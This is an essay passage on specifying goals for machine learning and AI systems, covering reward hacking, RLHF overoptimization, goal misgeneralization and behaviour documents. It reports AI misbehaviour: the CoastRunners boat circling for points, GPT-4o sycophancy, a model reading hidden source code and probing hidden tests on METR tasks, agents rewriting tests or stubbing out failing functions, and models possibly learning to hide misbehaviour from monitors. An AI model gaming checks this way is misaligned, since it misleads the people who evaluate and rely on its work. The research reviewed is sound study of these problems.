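Sometimes the developers could easily have stated the missing requirement. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes attempts to build Covid-19 detectors from chest scans. The scans of patients without the disease had come from children, so the classifiers learned to distinguish adults from children instead. No doctor would have accepted a diagnosis based on the patient's age, but nobody had included that requirement in the training, and the examples could not convey it even if every scan was labelled correctly.

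The paper's general point is that many unwanted behaviours violate requirements that people could have known before they collected any data. If so, the developers in these cases could have written those requirements down but did not. A sentence requiring scans of adults both with and without Covid-19 would have excluded this shortcut, although the model might have found another, such as the make of scanner.

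Researchers are looking for systematic ways to produce such sentences. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, suggest that engineers derive requirements for the data from a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. A diagram for the Covid-19 detectors might show that the hospital a scan came from affects both the patient's likely age and the label. Engineers could then ask for data in which age and diagnosis vary independently. The method depends on someone knowing about the influence, and the paper presents it as a vision, not a tested practice. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) proposes a framework that starts from stakeholders' needs and uses the system's failures to look for alternative requirements. That would catch some influences nobody had thought of, but only after they had caused a failure.

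### Parnas on machine learning

Parnas has criticised learning from data for much the same reason that he criticised SDI. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a column for *Communications of the ACM*, he wrote that building programs that learn seems easier than analysing the problem, but that the programs may be untrustworthy. They may fail in unusual situations, or go wrong because their experience was incomplete or biased. He was blunter in a 2018 talk, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, where he listed "a lazy way to solve a problem" among the things people mean by AI.

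Yet the column also contains one of the better arguments for using examples. When Parnas was a student, experts taught that programmers should write character-reading programs by asking people how they read characters, for instance how they told an "8" from a "B". The rules people gave consistently failed when programmers tried them. As Parnas put it, "People could do the job but could not explain how." Labels avoid this difficulty because people who cannot state the rule can still label thousands of eights and Bs correctly, and the program can learn from those labels.

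Parnas drew the opposite conclusion, that engineers should avoid the problem, but some of his evidence was already out of date. He wrote that websites could still keep out programs by asking visitors to type distorted letters, because nobody had solved character recognition. Google had announced in 2014 that its software could read the hardest of its own distorted-text puzzles with over 99% accuracy. He also claimed that neural networks could perform only simple tasks and that conventional programs were generally more efficient. Conventional programs can in principle compute anything a neural network can, but nobody has managed to write one by hand that recognises pedestrians as well as a trained network does, and by 2017 trained networks already performed better in practice on such tasks.

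His standard for trustworthy software is harder to dismiss, though it is very demanding. He wanted engineers to be able to show that a program would behave correctly in any situation that might arise. Much conventional software would fail that test, including the military programs whose bugs he described in 1985. Kästner points out that complete, formal specifications are rare in practice and that engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable components. A learned component may be another unreliable component of this kind. This argument is strongest when another part of the system can detect or tolerate the component's mistakes, so engineers still need to know what kinds of mistake to expect.

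Parnas did allow some uses of heuristics, by which he meant rules of thumb that do not always give the right answer. He thought a heuristic was safe if the specification permitted several acceptable solutions and the heuristic only chose among them. Training on the 200 labelled beam readings chooses one of the 2⁸²⁴ functions that fit the labels, which would be harmless if the lift company were content with any of them. The answer might hardly matter for some readings, such as one in which only the first, fourth and ninth beams are broken, if no real object could produce it. The reading produced by a small dog does matter, and it is missing because nobody brought a dog when the readings were collected. Both readings are absent from the data, and a training program cannot distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight.

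Written specifications have gaps too, and readers can mistake an oversight for permission. But an author can write "either answer is acceptable", and a reviewer can see where an answer is missing in a table such as the A-7's. The lift company could similarly go through the unlabelled readings and mark those it does not care about, which would be tedious but possible with ten beams.

Parnas's preferred remedy was to change the problem. He described an assembly line where workers threw their tools into a box and human assistants found them. Researchers could not get a robot to pick the right tool out of the heap, so they had the workers hand their tools to the robot, which recorded where it put each one. The lift company could similarly keep the doors open whenever any beam is broken. This rule needs no labels and protects the dog, the bag and anything else that breaks a beam. It also contradicts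 some of the 200 labels, because a dirty sensor would hold the doors open until someone cleaned it. The company can accept that inconvenience because it owns the lift and employs the cleaner, but a car maker has much less power to change the street.

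## What goes wrong when a goal is conveyed by rewards or ratings?

When labels are inadequate, developers can write a reward function by hand. This is a specification (S), because it defines which behaviour is better in terms of things the system can measure. It is usually very short. The A-7's requirements filled 500 pages, while the lift company's reward function is a single line that deducts a point for each second a passenger waits.

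The lift company's short rule has no visible gaps, because a reward function scores every situation, including those its author never considered. The company's 200 labelled beam readings, by contrast, left 824 without an answer. The rule counts only the seconds before a passenger gets in, so a lift would score well if it collected everyone who was waiting before letting anybody out, even though the people inside would ride past their own floors. The company could also deduct points for time spent in the lift, but the doors might then close early on people who walk slowly.

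### A boat that never finished the race

Most people who play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent, a program that chooses actions, which the AI company trained to maximise this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It scored about 20% more on average than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

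This is specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking. The requirement (R) was to finish the race, and the score served as the specification (S). The domain knowledge (K) was the researchers' false assumption that an agent with a high score would also finish. Nobody had designed the lagoon to exploit this assumption, but training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, so it can expose a false assumption much as an attacker would.

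Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind (2020), treats the targets as a shaping reward, one that an agent earns on the way to a goal. Designers add such rewards because an untrained boat would hardly ever reach the finish and so would have nothing to learn from. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based" (DeepMind, 2020). A potential-based reward would give the boat points for each metre gained along the course and take away the same points for each metre lost, so a boat that went round in a circle would gain nothing. This remedy suits a race, where progress is easy to measure, but many goals have no such measure.

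Joar Skalse and colleagues showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) that one reward can rarely stand in safely for another. They call two reward functions unhackable if a change in behaviour that raises the expected score on one can never lower it on the other. If the system may follow any policy (any rule for choosing actions), including policies that act partly at random, two reward functions that rank the policies differently are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score. The theorem proves that a loophole exists, but not that training will find it. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the system can choose from only a finite set of policies, so restricting what a system can do may help.

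### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A robot could instead treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with dirt and grass in mind and checks it on a map that contains no other terrain. If the robot later comes to a patch of lava, it may drive into it if it follows her reward function literally, because the function does not penalise lava.

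The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they are thinking of:

P(stated reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". V is how well the resulting behaviour serves the true goal in the designer's training environment, and β represents the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal, given the reward the designer stated.

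Suppose two possible goals agree about dirt and grass, but crossing lava is harmless under one and loses 100 points under the other. Alice's map has no lava, so the route her reward function produces there has the same V under either goal. Her choice of reward function is therefore no evidence for one goal over the other, and the robot has to allow for both. It plans for the worst case and goes round the lava.

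In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test maps, robots that used this method avoided the lava substantially better than robots that took the reward literally. The task became much harder for every method when the robot first had to classify each patch as dirt, grass or target, because it could then mistake lava for the target.

Unlike a program trained on labels, the robot has a way to handle its designer's omissions. It treats the worth of a feature as unknown if the feature made no difference in the environment the designer considered. This makes the robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they suggest that it ask the designer. The method also fails if the true goal is not among the possibilities the robot considers.

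Another limit is that both *Inverse Reward Design* and its follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assume that the stated reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. In CoastRunners, OpenAI's boat learned to circle in a lagoon during training. An agent that made this assumption would take the circling as evidence that its designers wanted the boat to go in circles.

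### Learning a reward from comparisons

OpenAI's account of the boat race suggested human feedback as a remedy, since a small amount might have stopped the circling. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to make a little feedback go a long way. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a training program adjusts it to increase the reward that a reward model predicts.
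2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better clip in each pair. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A second training program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The researchers used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Most people can recognise a good backflip, but writing a reward function for one is difficult. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The method still involved some writing, because the contractors who made many of the comparisons first read a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

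The reward model gives each clip, or each answer from a language model, a number r. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that a person chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards, as with chess ratings. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, an advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

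Suppose a language model can answer a question in two ways. Answer A is confident and wrong, while B is hesitant and right. The raters do not know the subject, and they prefer A 60% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives A's advantage:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model predicts the raters correctly here, but K contains the false assumption that raters prefer true answers. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. That correction would raise A's advantage to about 0.45, because it treats part of the other 40% of choices as accidental. It helps with random errors but makes a shared bias slightly worse.

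Further training can turn a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes an idealised form of this training, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(b × r), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A larger b favours high-reward answers more strongly. If the wrong answer's reward is higher than the right answer's by ln 1.5, each unit of b multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5. A model that originally gave the wrong answer 10% of the time would give it 14% of the time when b is 1, 46% when b is 5 and 87% when b is 10.

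According to *HARVE* (2026), reward models may be biased towards length or polish that adds nothing to an answer's accuracy. Its tests of eight openly available reward models found severe failures in some categories.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Even perfect raters could compare only a small share of possible outputs, and the reward model has to estimate ratings for the rest. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Collecting new comparisons during training let people correct such behaviour as it appeared.

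In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the problem grows as a model is optimised more strongly for the reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but eventually the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

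One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy ranks highest. For this method the gold score followed the formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in gold score, not a requirement. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from the original ones. α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β, which is unrelated to the designer's skill, sets how fast the proxy's errors erode the gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β).

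With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, the equivalent of choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 takes over 40 times as much work but gives a gain of only about 1.16. The researchers proposed the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, followed a similar formula with log d in place of the second d.

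Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. In these experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warned that the result might differ with other settings.

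Ordinary random error would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both followed a bell curve, each point gained on the proxy would raise the gold score by half a point on average. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different form or something other than noise was involved.

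The experiment treated the gold model's scores as correct, so it measured only how poorly the proxies matched them. It could not have detected the raters' preference for confident wrong answers, because no raters took part.

Those measurements used language models from 2022 and earlier, but later work found the same effect with newer methods. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality still rises and then falls, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these results well.

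More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on the possible gain that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, 500 times as many, raises the limit by only about 40%. Their experiments, with a much larger gold model, fitted this pattern closely, though again without human raters. They also review evidence that combining several reward models, or scoring cautiously where data are sparse, reduces the damage. But several reward models trained on the same raters' judgements would still share the 60% preference for the wrong answer.

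### The right reward and the wrong lesson

A system can also go wrong when its reward function is right. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that were rewarded only for collecting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

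The researchers call this goal misgeneralization: in a new setting, the system still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward, so it earns little of the intended one. Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the stated reward function distinguishes this from specification gaming. The circling boat scores well, so its developers need a better reward function, whereas the CoinRun agent scores nothing when it misses the coin, so its developers need different training levels. On every level the agent had played, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. This is an example of underspecification, like the two rules that fitted all the lift's labels.

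The agents became much more likely to seek the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. In both cases the researchers already knew which two goals the training had to distinguish.

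In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the designer cared more about the shape than the colour. Nothing in training had settled which mattered, and a designer might not have decided.

Ordinary test scores can hide the fact that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent mostly ran into the randomly placed coin on its way to the right, and when it missed the coin it kept going. It still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without that comparison, the score might suggest that the agent was trying to collect coins and needed more practice.

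### When users' approval became a reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause.

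OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

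Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both. SDI's simulators had a similar weakness when they were built on the same false assumptions as the program they tested.

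OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the missing requirement was known, but nobody had turned it into a test that could block a release. The company said it would add such tests and give more weight to testers' impressions. It was candid about the decision but gave no measurements that separate the effects of the different changes, so its explanation of the thumbs-up signal's role rests on its own judgement.

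### One model and three scores

Unstated requirements can also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. METR tests models on over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

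In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it had detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task does not allow. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another it built its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

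| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. Other benchmark results and the general trend led METR to think that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

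The highest estimate is still more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model and tasks. The estimates differ largely because they count different things as doing the task. If S is "produce a program that passes the hidden tests", reading the answer from hidden source code satisfies it. R is closer to "solve the problem by programming", and a human candidate would probably understand that without being told. But unstated requirements do not explain all the cheating, because METR's definition includes methods that the tasks explicitly prohibited. METR also believes the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

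METR has since enlarged its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new results for tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly but remained weaker where success depends on judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Where nobody can write a good check, a system has less to exploit but also less to learn from.

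### How well do the remedies work?

Some evidence suggests that more reinforcement learning makes specification gaming more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on identical tasks. The one trained by reinforcement learning, R1-Zero, exploited loopholes substantially more often than the other, V3, though this is only one pair of models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models gamed simple tests even without training on them, and that further reinforcement learning did not correct this. It concludes that the problem comes from optimising imperfect objectives with capable models, whatever the training details.

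Changes to the training method can still suppress particular kinds of gaming. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied coding tasks in which a model could rewrite the tests that checked its work. The models first tried this and failed, then went back to solving the problems, and later rewrote the tests successfully. Giving less credit to attempts that showed signs of shortcut-taking in the model's internal activity suppressed the behaviour. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept changes to the model close to those in training runs without gaming, which delayed the use of shortcuts on mathematics problems.

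*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that adding a term to the training objective reduced gaming on coding tasks to almost 0% under four different sets of instructions, while preserving most of the improvement in accuracy from training. The method does not need to detect cheating, so it might work against tricks nobody has thought of. However, the experiment measured only one known trick, in which the model gave a wrong solution along with its own test function that always reported success.

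Stating the missing requirement sometimes helps too. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that built a test called CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can be effective (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*). On CheatBench, the probability of cheating was 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Google's Gemini and 78% for xAI's Grok.

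The security company Gray Swan found a similar spread with its own 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, less than half its rate on CheatBench, so a measured rate depends as much on the choice of scenarios as on the model. But differences this large between competing products suggest that developers have considerable control over how often their models cheat.

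A low rate of observed misbehaviour can also mean that a model has become better at hiding it. Mazeika warned that training may inadvertently teach models to evade the systems that monitor them. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly overtly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

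## What can written specifications still do for AI systems?

AI models have improved fastest on tasks where a program can check the result. For some of these tasks, people had already produced a nearly complete specification for another purpose, so developers could give an AI system a very large job without first working out in detail what they wanted.

### An old program as the specification

Bun is a toolkit for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and kept crashing and leaking memory. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many memory mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), a blog post from July, Sumner reports that AI agents translated all of Bun into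 Rust in 11 days that May. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices, and he thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner has a stake in the result, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and the agents ran on a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5.

The agents worked from the old program and its tests. The old program determines what Bun does with any input, including inputs nobody has thought to test. Sumner wanted a close, file-by-file translation, so an agent unsure of a detail could look it up in the Zig code. The tests check Bun from the outside and would work whatever language it was written in. The Linux suite has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner accepted the new version only after it passed the whole suite on six platforms, and he did not skip or delete any tests.

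Rust often requires programmers to state how long each piece of memory has to last, but neither the program nor the tests recorded this. Sumner spent about three hours discussing translation patterns with Claude, and agents then worked out a lifetime for every field of every data structure. They tried the resulting guides on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another corrected them.

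When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, which satisfied his instruction as worded. He noticed because he was reading the output, and he told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation.

Even this specification had gaps. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation and failed after it), all since fixed. In one case, a line of Zig both checked a condition and added a file to a list. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust removes checks of that kind from the released program, which also removed the step that added the file. In another, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects exceeded the new limit, which exposed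 a mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

That copied mistake shows why the old program could not serve as the requirement (R). The old program sometimes crashed, and nobody wanted Bun to do that. For memory errors, the Rust compiler supplied a better standard, because its rules against using freed memory apply to any program. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version.

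The port has been in use since June, when Anthropic built it into its programming tool, Claude Code. Willison (2026), a blogger who writes about software, searched his installed copy in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files. Bun's developers also have an outside standard, because they want Bun to replace an older program, Node.js, without changes to users' code. According to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), the announcement of the first Rust release, Bun now passes 3,743 of Node.js's own test files, up from 1,450 in version 1.2.

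The Navy's A-7 team also set out to rebuild a working program, but first spent 17 person-months on its requirements. Bun's agents could skip that step because they only had to copy behaviour and didn't need to know what it was for. Anyone who wanted to add new behaviour to Bun would still have to decide what it should do.

### Theorems and proofs

Mathematicians can sometimes give an AI system a specification precise enough for a program to check the result reliably. In a proof assistant such as Lean, they state a theorem in a formal language, and a small program checks every step of a proposed proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. Even if an AI system produces a thousand wrong proofs before one passes, the user can accept that one without trusting the system or understanding the argument.

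The user does have to understand the statement. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone states it in Lean as follows:

There are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q with (p − q)² ≤ 4.

This is correct with ordinary subtraction, because the only primes that differ by one are 2 and 3. But when Lean subtracts one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another, the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 13 is 0. Every pair of 3 and a larger prime therefore meets the condition, which makes the statement easy to prove. Lean would rightly accept the proof, even though it proves nothing about twin primes.

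A mathematician who knows Lean could find this mistake by reading one line, however long the proof was. Unlike programs that act on the world, pure mathematics also needs no domain knowledge (K), because its theorems are about objects that the formal language defines and that no enemy can alter.

### What is left of Parnas's doubts

AI systems now routinely write working programs from a few paragraphs of English that describe a result and not a procedure. Parnas doubted that automatic programming would ever be practical in any form very different from ordinary programming, and much of that view has proved wrong. The Bun port is weaker evidence against him than its size suggests, because the Zig code was already a step-by-step procedure, and Parnas accepted that computers could translate such procedures. But a conventional translator needs an exact rule for every construction in the language,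 while the agents managed with a guide that took hours to write. On Sumner's benchmarks, the port ran 2% to 5% faster than the original.

His other objection, that nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification for SDI, still stands. Better programmers, human or artificial, do not supply that information.

Parnas had noticed that people also make mistakes when they specify a result. Two audits in 2026 measured how often such mistakes occurred in tests the AI industry had relied on.

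### When the tests are wrong

SWE-bench is a collection of real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. Those tests generally come from the human programmer's own repair. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers widely used it to compare models for the next year and a half.

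OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what happened when the company looked again. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair did not need. One repair had to contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description.
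- In 26, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The other seven had various faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a good model had found hard, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, the 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

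Some models passed faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these problems required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. A high score on such a test partly measures how much of the answer was in the model's training data.

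OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and published the findings in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them to be broken, while a separate review, with five engineers reviewing each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth.

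This audit also found the opposite fault, tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The best model's score had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

OpenAI had a reason to look for faults in the problems its models had failed, because the models compete on these benchmarks. But it published examples in enough detail for outsiders to check, and the weak tests it reported would have made its models look better than they were. Bun's tests probably worked better because its developers wrote them to describe Bun's behaviour in general, while the benchmark's tests only had to check one programmer's repair.

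### How behaviour documents enter training

Nobody can write tests like Bun's for most of what people ask a chatbot. Developers instead write behaviour documents, which state in ordinary language how a model should act, and use them in training.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is one way to train a model using written principles. A model answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful, criticises its own answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and developers use these choices instead of human comparisons to train a reward model.

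OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches a model to reason about a written specification. Developers show the model the relevant rules along with a request and have it work out, in writing, how they apply. A second model, also given the rules, grades the results. Developers then train the first model on the best results with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them. Further training uses the second model's grades as a reward.

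With both methods, the document affects training only after a model has interpreted it, much as annotators interpret the instructions a car maker gives them. If the document does not cover a case, or two of its principles conflict, the grading model will still produce a grade. Training treats that grade like any other, and nothing in the finished model shows which cases the document did not settle.

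### Rules and principles

Of the two best-known documents, OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules. First published in 2024 and revised several times since, it ranks instructions by their source, so that a developer who builds a product on the model can override a user, and OpenAI's fixed rules override both. It also gives many worked examples. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on judgement. It sets a few absolute prohibitions and a general order of priorities, but most of it explains the reasons for what Anthropic wants, in the hope that the model will apply them to cases nobody foresaw.

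Rules are easier to check than principles. If a rule requires a disclaimer on financial advice, anyone can see whether an answer has one. But somebody has to foresee each situation, as with the Soviet missile heading for East Germany, and a rule can produce silly results where its purpose does not apply. A principle such as "be objective" covers every conversation, but people can disagree about what it requires. Both documents combine rules and principles, and a developer has to choose how much to leave to the model's interpretation.

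### A stress test for the Model Spec

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where such documents conflict or give no guidance. They began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. AI models then wrote requests in which serving one value meant sacrificing the other, including versions in which the user strongly favoured one of the two. In one example, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs.

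This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. The team gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had a model score each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more, and counted 1.5 or above as high. For example, if six models scored 5 and six scored 2, the standard deviation would be exactly 1.5. In a set of 300,000 scenarios without near-duplicates, more than 70,000 substantially divided most of the models.

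Disagreement between companies is not a fault in anyone's document, because each company has its own idea of how a model should behave. The more useful results concern five OpenAI models, which all had the Model Spec as their standard. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with it, and the majority decided. The team took 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups:

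| Scenarios | All five models complied | None complied |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and the judges reject them all, there may be no answer that complies. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found real conflicts. For example, the Model Spec contained instructions to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid giving dangerous information. When a request might come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, answering breaks the second instruction and refusing breaks the first.

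Other cases exposed gaps in the document. One user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer because the document did not distinguish between refusals with and without such suggestions.

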